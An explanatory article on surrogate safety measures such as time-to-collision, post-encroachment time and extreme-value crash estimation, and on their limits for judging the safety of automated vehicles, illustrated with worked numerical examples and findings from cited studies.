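# Single-number safety measures for automated driving and what they leave out

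## Why safety is estimated without waiting for crashes

A surrogate safety measure is a number that traffic engineers calculate from the movements of road users and use in place of crash counts to estimate danger. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. Engineers began this work in the late 1960s, mainly to find dangerous junctions before they showed up in crash records. Regulators, researchers and manufacturers have since adopted the same measures for automated vehicles. A TTC value can determine whether a car passes a test, how well driving software scores, or whether the car brakes.

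Counting crashes is the obvious way to measure safety, because crashes are the harm itself and no theory is needed to connect them with danger. But it is slow, and the time it takes can be calculated.

### How many miles a comparison takes

Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 they had 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million of those miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, asked how far a fleet of automated vehicles would have to travel before anyone could tell that it did better. Suppose its true rate is 20% lower, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Write λ₀ for the human rate per mile and λ₁ for the fleet's. The distance needed is

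$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2 = 0.872\times10^{-8}\left(\frac{2.487}{0.218\times10^{-8}}\right)^2 \approx 11.3 \text{ billion miles.}$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Without that term, the required distance drops to 5 billion miles, but the test misses a real improvement half the time. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 518 years to cover the 11.3 billion miles.

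Over 11.3 billion miles, about 124 people would die at the human rate and about 99 at the fleet's rate. A count of 99 varies by chance by roughly its square root, 10, so the gap of 25 deaths is about two and a half times the chance variation. Over a tenth of that distance, the gap would be only 2.5 deaths, less than the chance variation of about 3. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 5% better than human drivers would have to drive 215 billion miles to demonstrate the difference.

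Even these figures are somewhat low, because they treat the human rate as a known constant. The journal version of *Driving to safety* adds that developers change the vehicle while the miles accumulate, so part of the evidence comes from earlier versions. The required mileage also grows as roads become safer. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) that there were 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes about 12.5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement.

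The hundred-car fleet is now out of date. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At roughly one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so the company does not yet publish a separate comparison of fatalities. The distance is long enough to compare more common outcomes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Crash counts can therefore establish whether automated driving is safer when the events are frequent enough and the difference is large. But this takes hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and the results combine many software releases because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics again,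 so they cannot show whether a recent update made the car worse.

### Missing crashes and late ones

Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that hurt someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those because they fear a higher premium. The share of crashes that go unreported is uncertain. Waymo's page gives two figures for property-damage crashes, 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, and cites the same federal study for both.

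Until a rule change in 2025, companies running automated vehicles had to log even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. To make these records comparable with those for human drivers, the institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, used the incident narratives to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and found that only 22% of incidents met that test. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million miles. It is hard to doubt that Waymo's crash rate was lower, but the exact percentage depends a good deal on human judgement about what people report.

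At a single junction, the main problem with waiting for crashes is delay. A crash has to happen, be reported and be mapped before it can inform a repair. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in their review, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, that misjudged gaps or aggressive right turns on red can go on for years at an intersection before they cause enough crashes to stand out. Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, objects on ethical grounds that judging a new vehicle by its collisions means letting people get hurt in order to find out how safe it is. The objection holds even though his company, Streetscope, has its own measure to promote.

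### Traffic conflicts and the scale of severity

Because crashes are rare, researchers study similar events that happen more often. Perkins and Harris (1968) developed the first formal procedure at General Motors. In *Traffic conflict characteristics*, they treated evasive action at intersections as a sign of accident potential. Roadside observers counted brake lights and sudden lane changes, sorted into more than twenty types of conflict. Kentucky's transportation department was using conflict data by 1972.

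Braking shows that a driver reacted but not how close the danger was, since a nervous driver may brake fifty metres out and a driver who never noticed the other car does not brake at all. For calculation, a traffic conflict is therefore defined without the reaction, as an encounter that would end in a crash if nobody changed speed or direction. In 1972 John Hayward proposed time-to-collision as a way to identify near misses, which he described loosely as events with "more than an ordinary amount of danger". It is the time left before two vehicles would collide if both continued "at their present speeds and on the same path".

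Later researchers arranged these events on a scale. At the bottom are interactions, the ordinary encounters that make up traffic, such as a car following another or a pedestrian waiting for a gap. Some interactions are conflicts, and some conflicts are severe enough to count as near misses. Crashes are at the top. As Salah and colleagues describe it, a conflict is usually classed as a near miss when some surrogate measure crosses a threshold, the value at which analysts take the measure to mean danger. The number of near misses counted in the same afternoon of traffic therefore depends partly on which measure and threshold the analysts choose.

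How much more common the milder events are depends on how they are defined. The 100-Car Study, a record of everyday driving published by the US Department of Transportation in 2006, defined a near-crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre, with braking harder than half the acceleration of gravity as one guide. Antonsson reports that it found about thirty near-crashes for each crash. At that ratio, an analyst can estimate the near-crash rate with about a thirtieth of the driving needed to estimate the crash rate to the same relative precision.

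But this precision applies only to the near-crash rate. It extends to the crash rate only if the ratio between the two stays about the same from one site, driver or vehicle to the next, which isn't guaranteed. A machine that brakes later than people do, but never fails to brake, could have more near-crashes per mile than a human driver and fewer crashes. The case for surrogate measures therefore depends on how well they predict crashes in practice, which has to be tested empirically.

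### From sensor to threshold

Nearly all current measures are computed through the same sequence of operations, and each operation discards some information. For example, a van might turn left across the path of an oncoming cyclist at a junction with a pole-mounted lidar unit, which measures distance with laser pulses.

The unit produces a cloud of points with a range of up to about 100 metres. The cloud leaves out anything hidden behind another vehicle and, in heavy rain or snow, some objects in the open. It also doesn't show faces or number plates. Salah and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage for privacy, but it also removes the van driver's gaze, and with it any evidence of whether the driver had noticed the cyclist. A camera may keep that detail, but it has to infer depth from a flat image and works poorly in glare and darkness.

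Software then groups the points into objects and links each object from one frame to the next to produce a trajectory, which records the object's position, speed and heading over time. It can lose a cyclist behind a van, or swap the identities of two road users who pass close together. These failures tend to cluster where two people are negotiating who goes first, so a tracker can do well on standard benchmarks and still fail at the moments that matter for safety. Engineers also filter the trajectories to remove jitter, but a filter strong enough to remove a false jump in speed may also smooth out real, sudden braking.

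The analyst can then either predict or observe the encounter itself. Prediction, as in TTC, extrapolates the present motion, usually assuming constant speed and direction. It covers only one possible future and leaves out the others, including the likely one in which the van driver sees the cyclist and stops. Observation means waiting until both have passed. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. It requires no assumption about what anyone was going to do, but it doesn't record how the gap came about. If the cyclist brakes to a standstill in fright and sets off again once the van has gone, the PET may be long enough to suggest that the encounter was safe.

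An encounter lasting a few seconds may produce dozens of values, and analysts commonly keep only the lowest. That value doesn't show how many people were involved, how long they were in danger or how much harm a collision would have done. Antonsson repeats an example from earlier research on driving simulators: minimum time to collision (TTC) is zero in every collision, whether one car nudges the other or hits it at a relative speed of 70 miles per hour.

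The last step compares the number with a threshold, which for TTC is often 1.5 seconds. Encounters at 1.4 and 0.3 seconds then count the same, and one at 1.6 seconds is not counted. Later steps cannot recover information that an earlier step removed, so if the lidar missed a cyclist, even a well-chosen threshold will not count that encounter.

### Four uses of the same number

Engineers first used these numbers to rank road sites, which can be done fairly well despite measurement errors. Suppose a van is 15 metres from a collision and closing at 10 metres per second, so the TTC is 1.5 seconds. If the tracker underestimates the closing speed by a tenth, the calculated TTC is 1.67 seconds and the near miss goes uncounted. Other errors add encounters that should not be counted. Overall, noise inflates the count, because many more encounters lie just above the threshold than just below it. But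 if the equipment is equally noisy at every junction, the counts still put the junctions in about the right order, and an engineer can check the video before anyone alters the road. Errors that differ between sites are more worrying, such as when a tree hides one crossing but not another.

Regulators use the numbers to approve vehicles. On a test track, instruments can measure positions accurately, so sensing and tracking matter less. The choice of threshold and test situations matters more, because a car that meets the threshold in those few situations passes, however it behaves in others.

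Developers and researchers also use these numbers to score or train driving software. Positions in a simulator are exact, so the main weakness there is reducing safety to one number. Training favours any behaviour that improves the score, and the software is not penalised for anything the number leaves out. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target.

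At runtime, while the vehicle is driving, the number triggers an action such as emergency braking. Errors matter more here than in site ranking, because the system must act on a single encounter, without a week of others to average it against or an engineer to check the video. If a tracker underestimates the closing speed by a tenth, the calculated TTC falls to 1.5 seconds at 13.5 metres from the collision instead of 15, and that delay in braking can be enough to cause a crash. Overestimating the danger also does harm. If noise pushes one harmless encounter in a thousand below the threshold, a site ranking hardly changes, but a car that meets a thousand road users a day will brake hard for no reason about once a day, which can endanger the drivers behind it.

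Timing also narrows the choice of measure. PET cannot be used to warn of the encounter it describes, because it can be calculated only after that encounter is over. Salah and colleagues note that some smoothing methods draw on samples from after the moment in question. An analyst working from recordings already has those samples, but a car has to wait for them, and waiting half a second would use up a third of a 1.5-second TTC. The car's braking also changes the traffic that its sensors measure next, so a false alarm can create a real conflict with the vehicle behind.

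## Time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed TTC as the unit for a scale of danger. When one vehicle follows another, calculating it takes a single division. Let d be the gap from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and let v be the closing speed, which is the follower's speed minus the leader's. If neither vehicle changes speed, the gap after t seconds is d − vt. It reaches zero at

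$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{d}{v}.$$

A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) is 30 metres behind a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision (TTC) is 3 seconds.

TTC does not forecast when a crash will happen, because the formula assumes constant speed and direction and drivers nearly always react. *A Short-Term Storytelling Framework for Understanding Surrogate Safety Measures* (2025) treats each surrogate safety measure as a short story about what the leader and the follower do over the next few seconds, and compares ten common measures on that basis. Most variants of TTC change the assumptions about what the vehicles do but use much the same arithmetic.

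### Equal times, unequal danger

Suppose a car is 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second. On a faster road, a car is 60 metres behind another and closing at 30. Both have a TTC of 2 seconds. The difference appears when the followers brake. At a constant braking rate a, the closing speed falls evenly from v to zero in v/a seconds. It averages v/2 over that time, so the cars come v²/2a closer together. This distance must not exceed d, which makes the required deceleration

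$$a_{\mathrm{req}}=\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{v}{2\,\mathrm{TTC}}.$$

The slow pair needs 25/20 = 1.25 m/s² of braking and the fast pair needs 900/120 = 7.5 m/s². The braking needed at a given TTC rises in proportion to the closing speed, as the right-hand form of the equation shows.

*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), a catalogue of 43 measures, reproduces a severity scale for required deceleration on which 1.25 m/s² counts as a "reaction" and 6 m/s² or more as "emergency braking". Whether the fast car can avoid the crash depends on the road, because a car cannot brake harder than its tyres grip. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the limit is about 5.9 m/s², and the fast car will hit the car in front unless there is room to steer around it.

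Even 7.5 m/s² is optimistic, because the formula is based on the driver braking immediately. If the driver takes R seconds to react, the required deceleration becomes v/(2(TTC − R)). A one-second reaction raises it to 2.5 m/s² for the slow pair and 15 m/s² for the fast pair, which no ordinary car can achieve. If the TTC is shorter than the reaction time, braking cannot prevent the collision. This version is more realistic, but the analyst has to assume a reaction time, because nobody can measure in advance how quickly a particular driver will react on a given day.

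If nobody brakes, the fast pair also crashes much harder. For vehicles of the same mass, the energy of the relative motion grows with the square of the closing speed, so it is 36 times greater. The risk of death grows even faster. Westhofen cites a 1993 rule that estimates the probability of death by dividing a vehicle's change in speed during the crash by 31.74 metres per second and raising the result to the fourth power. Two equal cars that stay together after the impact share the closing speed evenly, so each changes speed by 2.5 metres per second in the slow crash and by 15 in the fast one. The rule then gives about 1 death in 26,000 slow crashes and 1 in 20 fast ones. The rule is a rough fit, and the smaller figure may be far off, but a TTC of 2 seconds can clearly precede either a dented bumper or a fatal crash.

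In *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, a 2003 report for the US Federal Highway Administration, Gettman and Head treat likelihood and severity separately. They use TTC, PET and braking to indicate how likely a conflict was to end in a collision, and the highest speed and largest speed difference to indicate how bad that collision would have been. An engineer may then be less concerned about a junction with many low-speed conflicts than one with a few very fast ones. Severity also depends on mass, but Mullakkal Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway*, found that none of the conventional measures they compared includes it. A TTC of 2 seconds, for example, doesn't distinguish a cyclist approaching a parked car from a loaded lorry approaching a cyclist.

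Required deceleration measures how hard the driver must brake, while TTC measures how soon the cars will collide if nobody reacts, so required deceleration cannot simply replace TTC. Calculating one from the other requires the closing speed. A car one metre behind another and closing at one metre per second needs to brake at only 0.5 m/s², but its driver has less than a second to start.

### When the gap is not closing

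If the follower is travelling at the leader's speed, v is zero and the formula is undefined. If the leader is faster, the formula gives a negative time. In both cases the vehicles will never collide if their speeds stay constant, so analysts set TTC to infinity.

Time-to-collision (TTC) is correct if both cars keep their current speeds, but that assumption makes it badly misleading about tailgating. If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with 10 metres between them, the TTC is infinite, even though the follower is a third of a second behind, well inside the distance at which German police can issue a fine. A variant called TTC with disturbance instead assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the follower keeps its speed. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the gap closes in √(2 × 10/8), or about 1.6 seconds. However, this variant also gives low values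 in dense traffic where nobody has any reason to brake.

A single infinite value also makes an average infinite, so some researchers cap TTC at a few seconds. Others use its inverse, v/d, which is zero when the gap is steady and rises as the danger grows. Mullakkal Babu and colleagues note that designers of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, often use the inverse. The inverse works better in a controller because it passes smoothly through zero as the leader pulls away, whereas TTC jumps to infinity.

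### Adding acceleration

Modified TTC, which Ozbay and colleagues introduced in 2008, replaces constant speed with constant acceleration. If a is the follower's acceleration minus the leader's, the collision time is the smallest positive solution of

$$d = vt+\tfrac{1}{2}at^2.$$

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, and the car in front is braking at 4 m/s². Ordinary TTC is 4 seconds because it ignores the braking. Modified TTC, which accounts for it, is 2.15 seconds. The table shows five measures for this moment, assuming a maximum braking rate of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of one second.

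| Measure | What the leader does | What the follower does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed | 4.0 s |
| Modified TTC | Keeps its acceleration | Keeps its acceleration | 2.15 s |
| TTC with disturbance | Brakes as hard as it can | Keeps its speed | 1.7 s |
| Required deceleration | Keeps its speed | Brakes at once, just hard enough | 0.63 m/s² |
| Required deceleration with reaction time | Keeps its speed | Waits one second, then brakes just hard enough | 0.83 m/s² |

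The values differ only because their assumptions differ. The 0.63 m/s² looks harmless only because the formula assumes the leader is holding its speed, when it is actually braking. If the leader brakes to a standstill, the follower has to brake at about 4.5 m/s², seven times as hard.

But accounting for acceleration can also hide danger. In the earlier example, a car is 60 metres behind another and closing at 30 metres per second. If its driver brakes at 7.6 m/s², slightly more than the required 7.5, the cars just miss each other, so the equation has no solution and modified TTC is infinite, the same as on an empty road. Yet the driver is in the middle of an emergency stop that will fail if the tyres slip or the driver eases off the brake.

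Acceleration is also hard to measure. A tracker usually has to infer it from successive speeds, which amplifies the jitter, and smoothing the result takes time. In *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022) cite work from 1990 and argue that assuming constant acceleration tends to make predictions less realistic. This is plausible for city traffic, where a driver seldom holds one braking rate for several seconds. The assumption causes less error in a short, steady manoeuvre on a motorway.

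### Adding a second dimension

All of these formulas place both vehicles on one line. When a lorry drifts towards a car beside it in the next lane, there is no gap ahead to divide by the closing speed, so ordinary TTC does not detect the coming sideswipe.

A version of two-dimensional TTC that Guo and colleagues published in 2023 takes the smaller of two times. The first is the time until the lengthwise gap would close, which counts as a collision only if the vehicles would overlap sideways at that moment. The second is the time until the sideways gap would close, which counts only if they would overlap lengthwise. The method assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which is roughly true in a gentle lane change but not in a sharp one. It suits articulated lorries particularly badly, because the tractor and trailer point in different directions during a turn.

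Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, corrected for this by rotating the lorry's dimensions and speeds into the car's frame of reference. They calculated a TTC for the tractor, followed the trailer's path behind it in small time steps, and kept whichever collision came first. They tested the method on 30 cut-ins in the driving simulator CARLA, with trailers of three lengths. In each, a lorry moved into the path of a car travelling at up to 80 km/h. Half the runs ended in a sideswipe and half in a rear-end collision.

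In the sideswipe that Behera and colleagues describe in detail, ordinary TTC at first indicated a collision but stopped indicating one about 1.6 seconds before the trailer hit the car. The method of Guo and colleagues, applied separately to the tractor and the trailer, indicated a collision in every run but identified only 7 of the 15 sideswipes as sideswipes, while the new measure identified 14. Behera and colleagues also compared the predicted times 1.38 seconds before impact, a typical driver's response time in daylight. For sideswipes, the mean error was 9.7% with the new measure and 32.3% with the older one, or roughly 0.13 seconds against 0.45. For rear-end collisions, the older one did slightly better, with an error of 4.8% against 6.2%. Adding acceleration to the new measure changed its errors only a little, to 12.2% for sideswipes and 5.5% for rear-end collisions.

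The gain for sideswipes is large enough to take seriously, but the test was easy because the simulator supplied exact positions and every run ended in a crash by design. Without runs that avoided a crash, the results show how often the measure misses or misjudges a collision, but not how often it would raise a false alarm beside a lorry that stays in its lane. Predictions also varied much more when they were made further ahead of the crash. Two seconds before a sideswipe with the 13-metre trailer, the middle half of the predicted times spanned about three seconds.

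Drivers turning at a junction slow down and steer whether or not anyone is in the way, so extending their present motion in a straight line can predict collisions that were never going to happen and miss real ones. Johnsson and Laureshyn instead collect the paths of drivers and cyclists who crossed the same junction with nobody in their way. They find the paths that resemble a road user's path so far, and treat each as one possible future. In one of their illustrations, 54 unhindered vehicles and 60 cyclists give up to 3,240 pairs of futures, some with a collision and some without.

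The share of pairs that collide estimates the probability of a collision course. The TTC is an average over the colliding pairs, weighted by probability:

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\mathrm{TTC}_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

Dividing by the total collision probability removes that probability from the result. If every collision happens after 2 seconds, the TTC is 2 seconds whether 5% or 95% of the futures end in a collision. An analyst who uses this version of TTC therefore has to report the collision probability with it.

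### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) requires no prediction. Gettman and Head define it with timestamps. For example, when a van turns left across the path of an oncoming car, the van enters the shared patch of road at t₁ and its rear bumper leaves at t₃. The car arrives at t₅, so PET is t₅ − t₃. Gettman and Head also record t₂, when the car's driver begins to brake, and t₄, when the car would have arrived at its original speed.

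In two invented encounters, a car and a van cross the same patch of road. In the calm one, the car approaches at a steady speed and arrives long after the van has gone. In the other, the car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 24 metres from the patch when its driver brakes at 7.5 m/s². It stops two seconds later, 9 metres short of the patch, just as the van clears the road. The driver then accelerates at 2 m/s² and reaches the patch in three seconds.

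| | Calm pass | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Van enters (t₁) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Car's driver brakes (t₂) | – | 8.0 |
| Van leaves (t₃) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Car would have arrived (t₄) | 13.0 | 9.6 |
| Car arrives (t₅) | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| PET (t₅ − t₃) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Projected gap (t₄ − t₃) | 3.0 | −0.4 |

The PETs are identical but the projected gaps differ, and the negative one means that the car would have arrived while the van was still in its way. Gettman and Head call the projected gap "time to collision" at crossing points, although a positive value means that the two vehicles would have missed each other. Anyone comparing TTC figures from different studies needs to check which quantity the researchers calculated.

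PET also becomes available late, which in the emergency stop means at 13.0 seconds, five seconds after the driver braked. It can't be measured at all if both vehicles enter the patch before either leaves, or if one stops inside it, because there is no gap to time. If the driver swerves around the patch, the recorded times no longer describe how the two vehicles avoided each other.

PET also depends on the size of the patch. If two cyclists cross at 5 metres per second each and an analyst draws the patch two metres larger on every side, the first cyclist leaves it 0.4 seconds later and the second enters it 0.4 seconds earlier. The PET drops by 0.8 seconds, although the cyclists' movements are the same. If the patch is large enough, the PET can be zero without a crash.

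A short PET is fairly good evidence that two road users came close, but weaker evidence of danger, because a pedestrian may deliberately step out just behind a passing car.

### Predicting the gap

A warning system cannot wait for t₅, so it has to predict the gap. Time advantage is the predicted difference between the two road users' arrival times at the point where their paths cross, assuming they keep their present speeds and directions. Suppose a car is 30 metres from the crossing point at 10 metres per second, and a cyclist is 10 metres away at 5 metres per second. The car will arrive in 3 seconds and the cyclist in 2, so the time advantage is 1 second. If that is long enough for the cyclist to get clear, they are not on a collision course and the TTC is infinite, but a small hesitation by the cyclist would put them on one. Time advantage therefore detects narrow misses that TTC leaves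 out.

A drawback of time advantage is that, like TTC, it depends on a prediction. It also ignores how far off the encounter is. Two road users who are 2 and 3 seconds away have a time advantage of 1 second, but so do a car 30 seconds away and a cyclist 29 seconds away, either of which may change speed several times before arriving. A scaled version in Westhofen's catalogue multiplies the difference by the sum of the two arrival times. The near encounter then scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the distant one 1 × 59 = 59, where a low score means danger. The weighting is sensible but arbitrary, because uncertainty doesn't have to grow in exactly that way.

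Mullakkal Babu and colleagues apply the same idea to lane changes by recalculating a predicted PET at every time step. Their version can be negative, which makes it awkward for adding up the risk from several vehicles, because negative and positive values would cancel out.

### One value for a whole encounter

At 15 video frames per second, a four-second encounter yields 60 TTC values, and most studies report only the minimum. Hayward favored the minimum, arguing that it marks the moment when the vehicles were closest to colliding. But it is also the summary most exposed to measurement error, since a single bad frame can set it.

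TTC can also make ordinary driving look dangerous. Suppose a driver brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and stops one metre behind a stationary queue. At speed v, the remaining gap is one metre plus the braking distance, v²/4, so the TTC is 1/v + v/4. This is lowest at 2 m/s, where it equals 1 second. Every driver who approaches faster than that and stops in this way therefore records a minimum TTC of 1 second, which is below the common threshold of 1.5 seconds even though the braking is gentle throughout.

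An older alternative is to take the TTC at the moment when one of the road users begins to brake or swerve. The Swedish researcher Christer Hydén proposed this in 1977 and called it time-to-accident. Johnsson and Laureshyn prefer it because, when an evasive action starts, the same situation could still end in a crash or in nothing. The lowest TTC is known only after the crash has been avoided, so it mixes the danger that arose with the skill or luck that ended it. They also cite a 1991 experiment in which observers watched videos of conflicts that stopped at different stages. The opening stage was enough to predict how severe the observers would judge the whole event, and the later stages hardly changed their opinion.

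The argument is persuasive when there is a clear evasive action, but the moment of that action is hard to find automatically. Johnsson and Laureshyn look for the point where a road user's path stops resembling any unhindered path. Their algorithm agreed very well with four experienced observers when road users arrived undisturbed. It fails when a road user is already reacting to someone else, and they found that conflicts were more common in those situations. Many analysts keep to the minimum value because it is easy to compute.

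Two further summaries use more of the record. Time-exposed TTC adds up the time that TTC spends at or below a threshold τ. Time-integrated TTC also counts how far below the threshold it falls:

$$\mathrm{TET}=\int \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{TTC}(t)\le\tau]\,dt,\qquad \mathrm{TIT}=\int \max(\tau-\mathrm{TTC}(t),\,0)\,dt.$$

The bracket in the first integral equals 1 while the condition holds and 0 otherwise. TET is in seconds and TIT is in seconds squared. Both integrate over time, so one bad frame affects them less than it affects the minimum TTC.

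Here are two invented encounters, each with a TTC value every half second. In encounter A, a car cuts in 4 metres ahead of another, travelling 4 metres per second slower than the car behind. The driver behind brakes hard half a second later, and the danger soon passes. In encounter B, a driver approaches a stationary queue at 5 metres per second, brakes rather late and slows in step with the shrinking gap, stopping less than a metre short.

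| | TTC every half second | Minimum | TET, τ = 1.5 s | TIT, τ = 1.5 s | TIT, τ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ∞, ∞, 1.0, 0.5, 2.5, ∞, ∞, ∞ | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.75 s² | 1.25 s² |
| B | 1.9, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, ∞ | 1.2 s | 3.0 s | 0.60 s² | 2.15 s² |

A is much more dangerous when judged by minimum TTC, but B is three times worse when judged by the time spent below 1.5 seconds. Raising the threshold for time-integrated TTC from 1.5 to 2 seconds reverses the ranking, from A being slightly more dangerous to B being much more dangerous. Required deceleration supports the view that A was the closer call, since it peaks at 4 m/s² in A and at about 1.8 m/s² in B. But a researcher studying how much of a journey drivers spend with little margin would have good reason to count B more heavily.

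In *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*, Michelaraki, Orfanou and colleagues found no consistent thresholds across studies, even for TTC and PET. Some researchers treat a PET of up to 1 second as critical, while others set the threshold for a conflict at 3 seconds. For time advantage, the limits range from 2 to 10 seconds. Some of this variation is reasonable. One classification in their review requires a TTC above 4 seconds for a safe encounter when the pedestrian crosses first, but only above 3 seconds when the vehicle does. The larger margin makes sense because a car needs many metres to stop, whereas a pedestrian waiting for a car to pass can stop within a step.

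## How well the measures predict crashes

A surrogate measure may rank places by danger, estimate how many crashes will happen there, or give enough warning in a single encounter for someone to act. A measure that does one of these well can still fail at the others. Suppose at every junction in a city, one severe conflict in 5,000 ends in a crash. Counting severe conflicts then ranks the junctions correctly by danger. But an engineer who doesn't know the ratio can't convert the counts into crashes, and an alarm that sounds at every severe conflict is false 4,999 times out of 5,000.

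### Ranking junctions

Researchers at Purdue University compared post-encroachment times (PETs) with crash records at junctions with traffic lights. They filmed eight hours of traffic at each junction, according to *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, a dissertation from the project. Neither of the two image-processing systems they tried was accurate enough, so they went through the video frame by frame. The project's report, *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, describes a statistically significant relationship between PET counts and crash counts.

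This is weaker than showing that PET ranks junctions correctly. Busy junctions tend to have more close passes and more crashes, so a simple traffic count, which is much cheaper to collect, might rank them nearly as well.

Crash records are also a noisy standard to test against. If two junctions have expected totals of 4 and 6 crashes over the years on record, the safer one will still record at least as many crashes as the other about a third of the time. Even a perfect measure would therefore seem to misrank some junctions.

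### Estimating the number of crashes

Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, used extreme value theory to estimate the number of crashes from near misses. This method is used to estimate the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists, for example, use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. In road safety, it needs no crash records for calibration, so those records can serve as an independent check on the estimates.

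The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose one type of collision and a measure of how close road users come to it, such as PET for vehicles on crossing roads. A PET of zero means a collision.
2. Divide the recording into equal periods and keep only the shortest PET in each.
3. Reverse the sign, so that 1.3 seconds becomes −1.3. The theory deals with maxima, and the most dangerous encounter now has the largest value.
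4. Fit a generalized extreme value distribution to these values.
5. Read off the probability that the worst value in a period reaches zero.

The distribution gives the probability that the worst value in a period is no higher than z:

$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

The location μ indicates where the worst values usually lie, and the scale σ how widely they spread. The shape ξ determines how quickly the dangerous end of the distribution thins out. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)). This family is used because if the distribution of the largest of many independent values, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable form, that form must belong to the family, much as averages tend towards the bell curve.

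If the location is −1.5 seconds and the scale is 0.3 seconds, a collision is 1.5/0.3 = 5 scale units beyond the location, and its probability is 1 − G(0). The table gives the result for three shapes, assuming each period is one rush hour and a year has 500 rush hours.

| Shape ξ | Median worst PET | Worst PET in the most dangerous 1 period in 20 | Probability of a crash per period | Crashes per year |
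|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 s | below 0.61 s | 1 − exp(−e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0067 | 3.4 |
| −0.1 | 1.39 s | below 0.73 s | 1 − exp(−0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.001 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 1.39 s | below 0.83 s | 0 | 0 |

At a shape of −0.2, the term in square brackets is zero when z is zero, so the distribution ends there and the model gives a crash zero probability. Yet all three distributions have the same median and differ only slightly in the worst twentieth of periods. The estimated number of crashes depends mostly on the shape, which is the parameter that the data determine least well. With a hundred periods of data, the standard error of the shape is about 0.07, so a junction with a true shape of −0.1 could easily produce an estimate close to 0 or −0.2.

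Songchitruksa and Tarko tested the method on right-angle collisions at twelve junctions. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the range expected from chance variation in the crash records. These ranges are wide, since a record of four crashes is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about one to ten. If they were the usual 95% ranges, the estimates of an error-free method would have fallen within them at eleven or twelve junctions. The result is encouraging for a method that used a day of video and no crash data, but an engineer couldn't rely on its estimate for any one junction.

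Keeping only one value per period also discards useful data, such as the second-worst encounter of a bad hour, and keeps harmless encounters from quiet hours. The alternative is to keep every encounter beyond a threshold and fit a related distribution, the generalized Pareto. The analyst then has to choose a threshold strict enough to exclude ordinary traffic but lax enough to leave sufficient data to fit. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the two methods on PETs from 4,189 lane changes. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* makes the same comparison for head-on collisions during overtaking, using the minimum time-to-collision (TTC) with the oncoming vehicle.

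More recent work addresses the shortage of data by analysing many sites together. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (Anis, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied hierarchical Bayesian extreme value models to sensor data from Waymo vehicles. A hierarchical model assumes that the parameters at different sites come from a common distribution, and pulls an uncertain estimate for one site towards the average of the rest. Suppose 30 periods at one junction give an estimated shape of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.13, while the shapes at similar junctions average −0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Weighting the two by their precision gives a shape of −0.08. With the location and scale used above, the estimated crash probability falls from 0.0115 to 0.0017 per period. The lower estimate is probably an improvement if the junctions are alike, but a serious error if this one is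 unusually dangerous.

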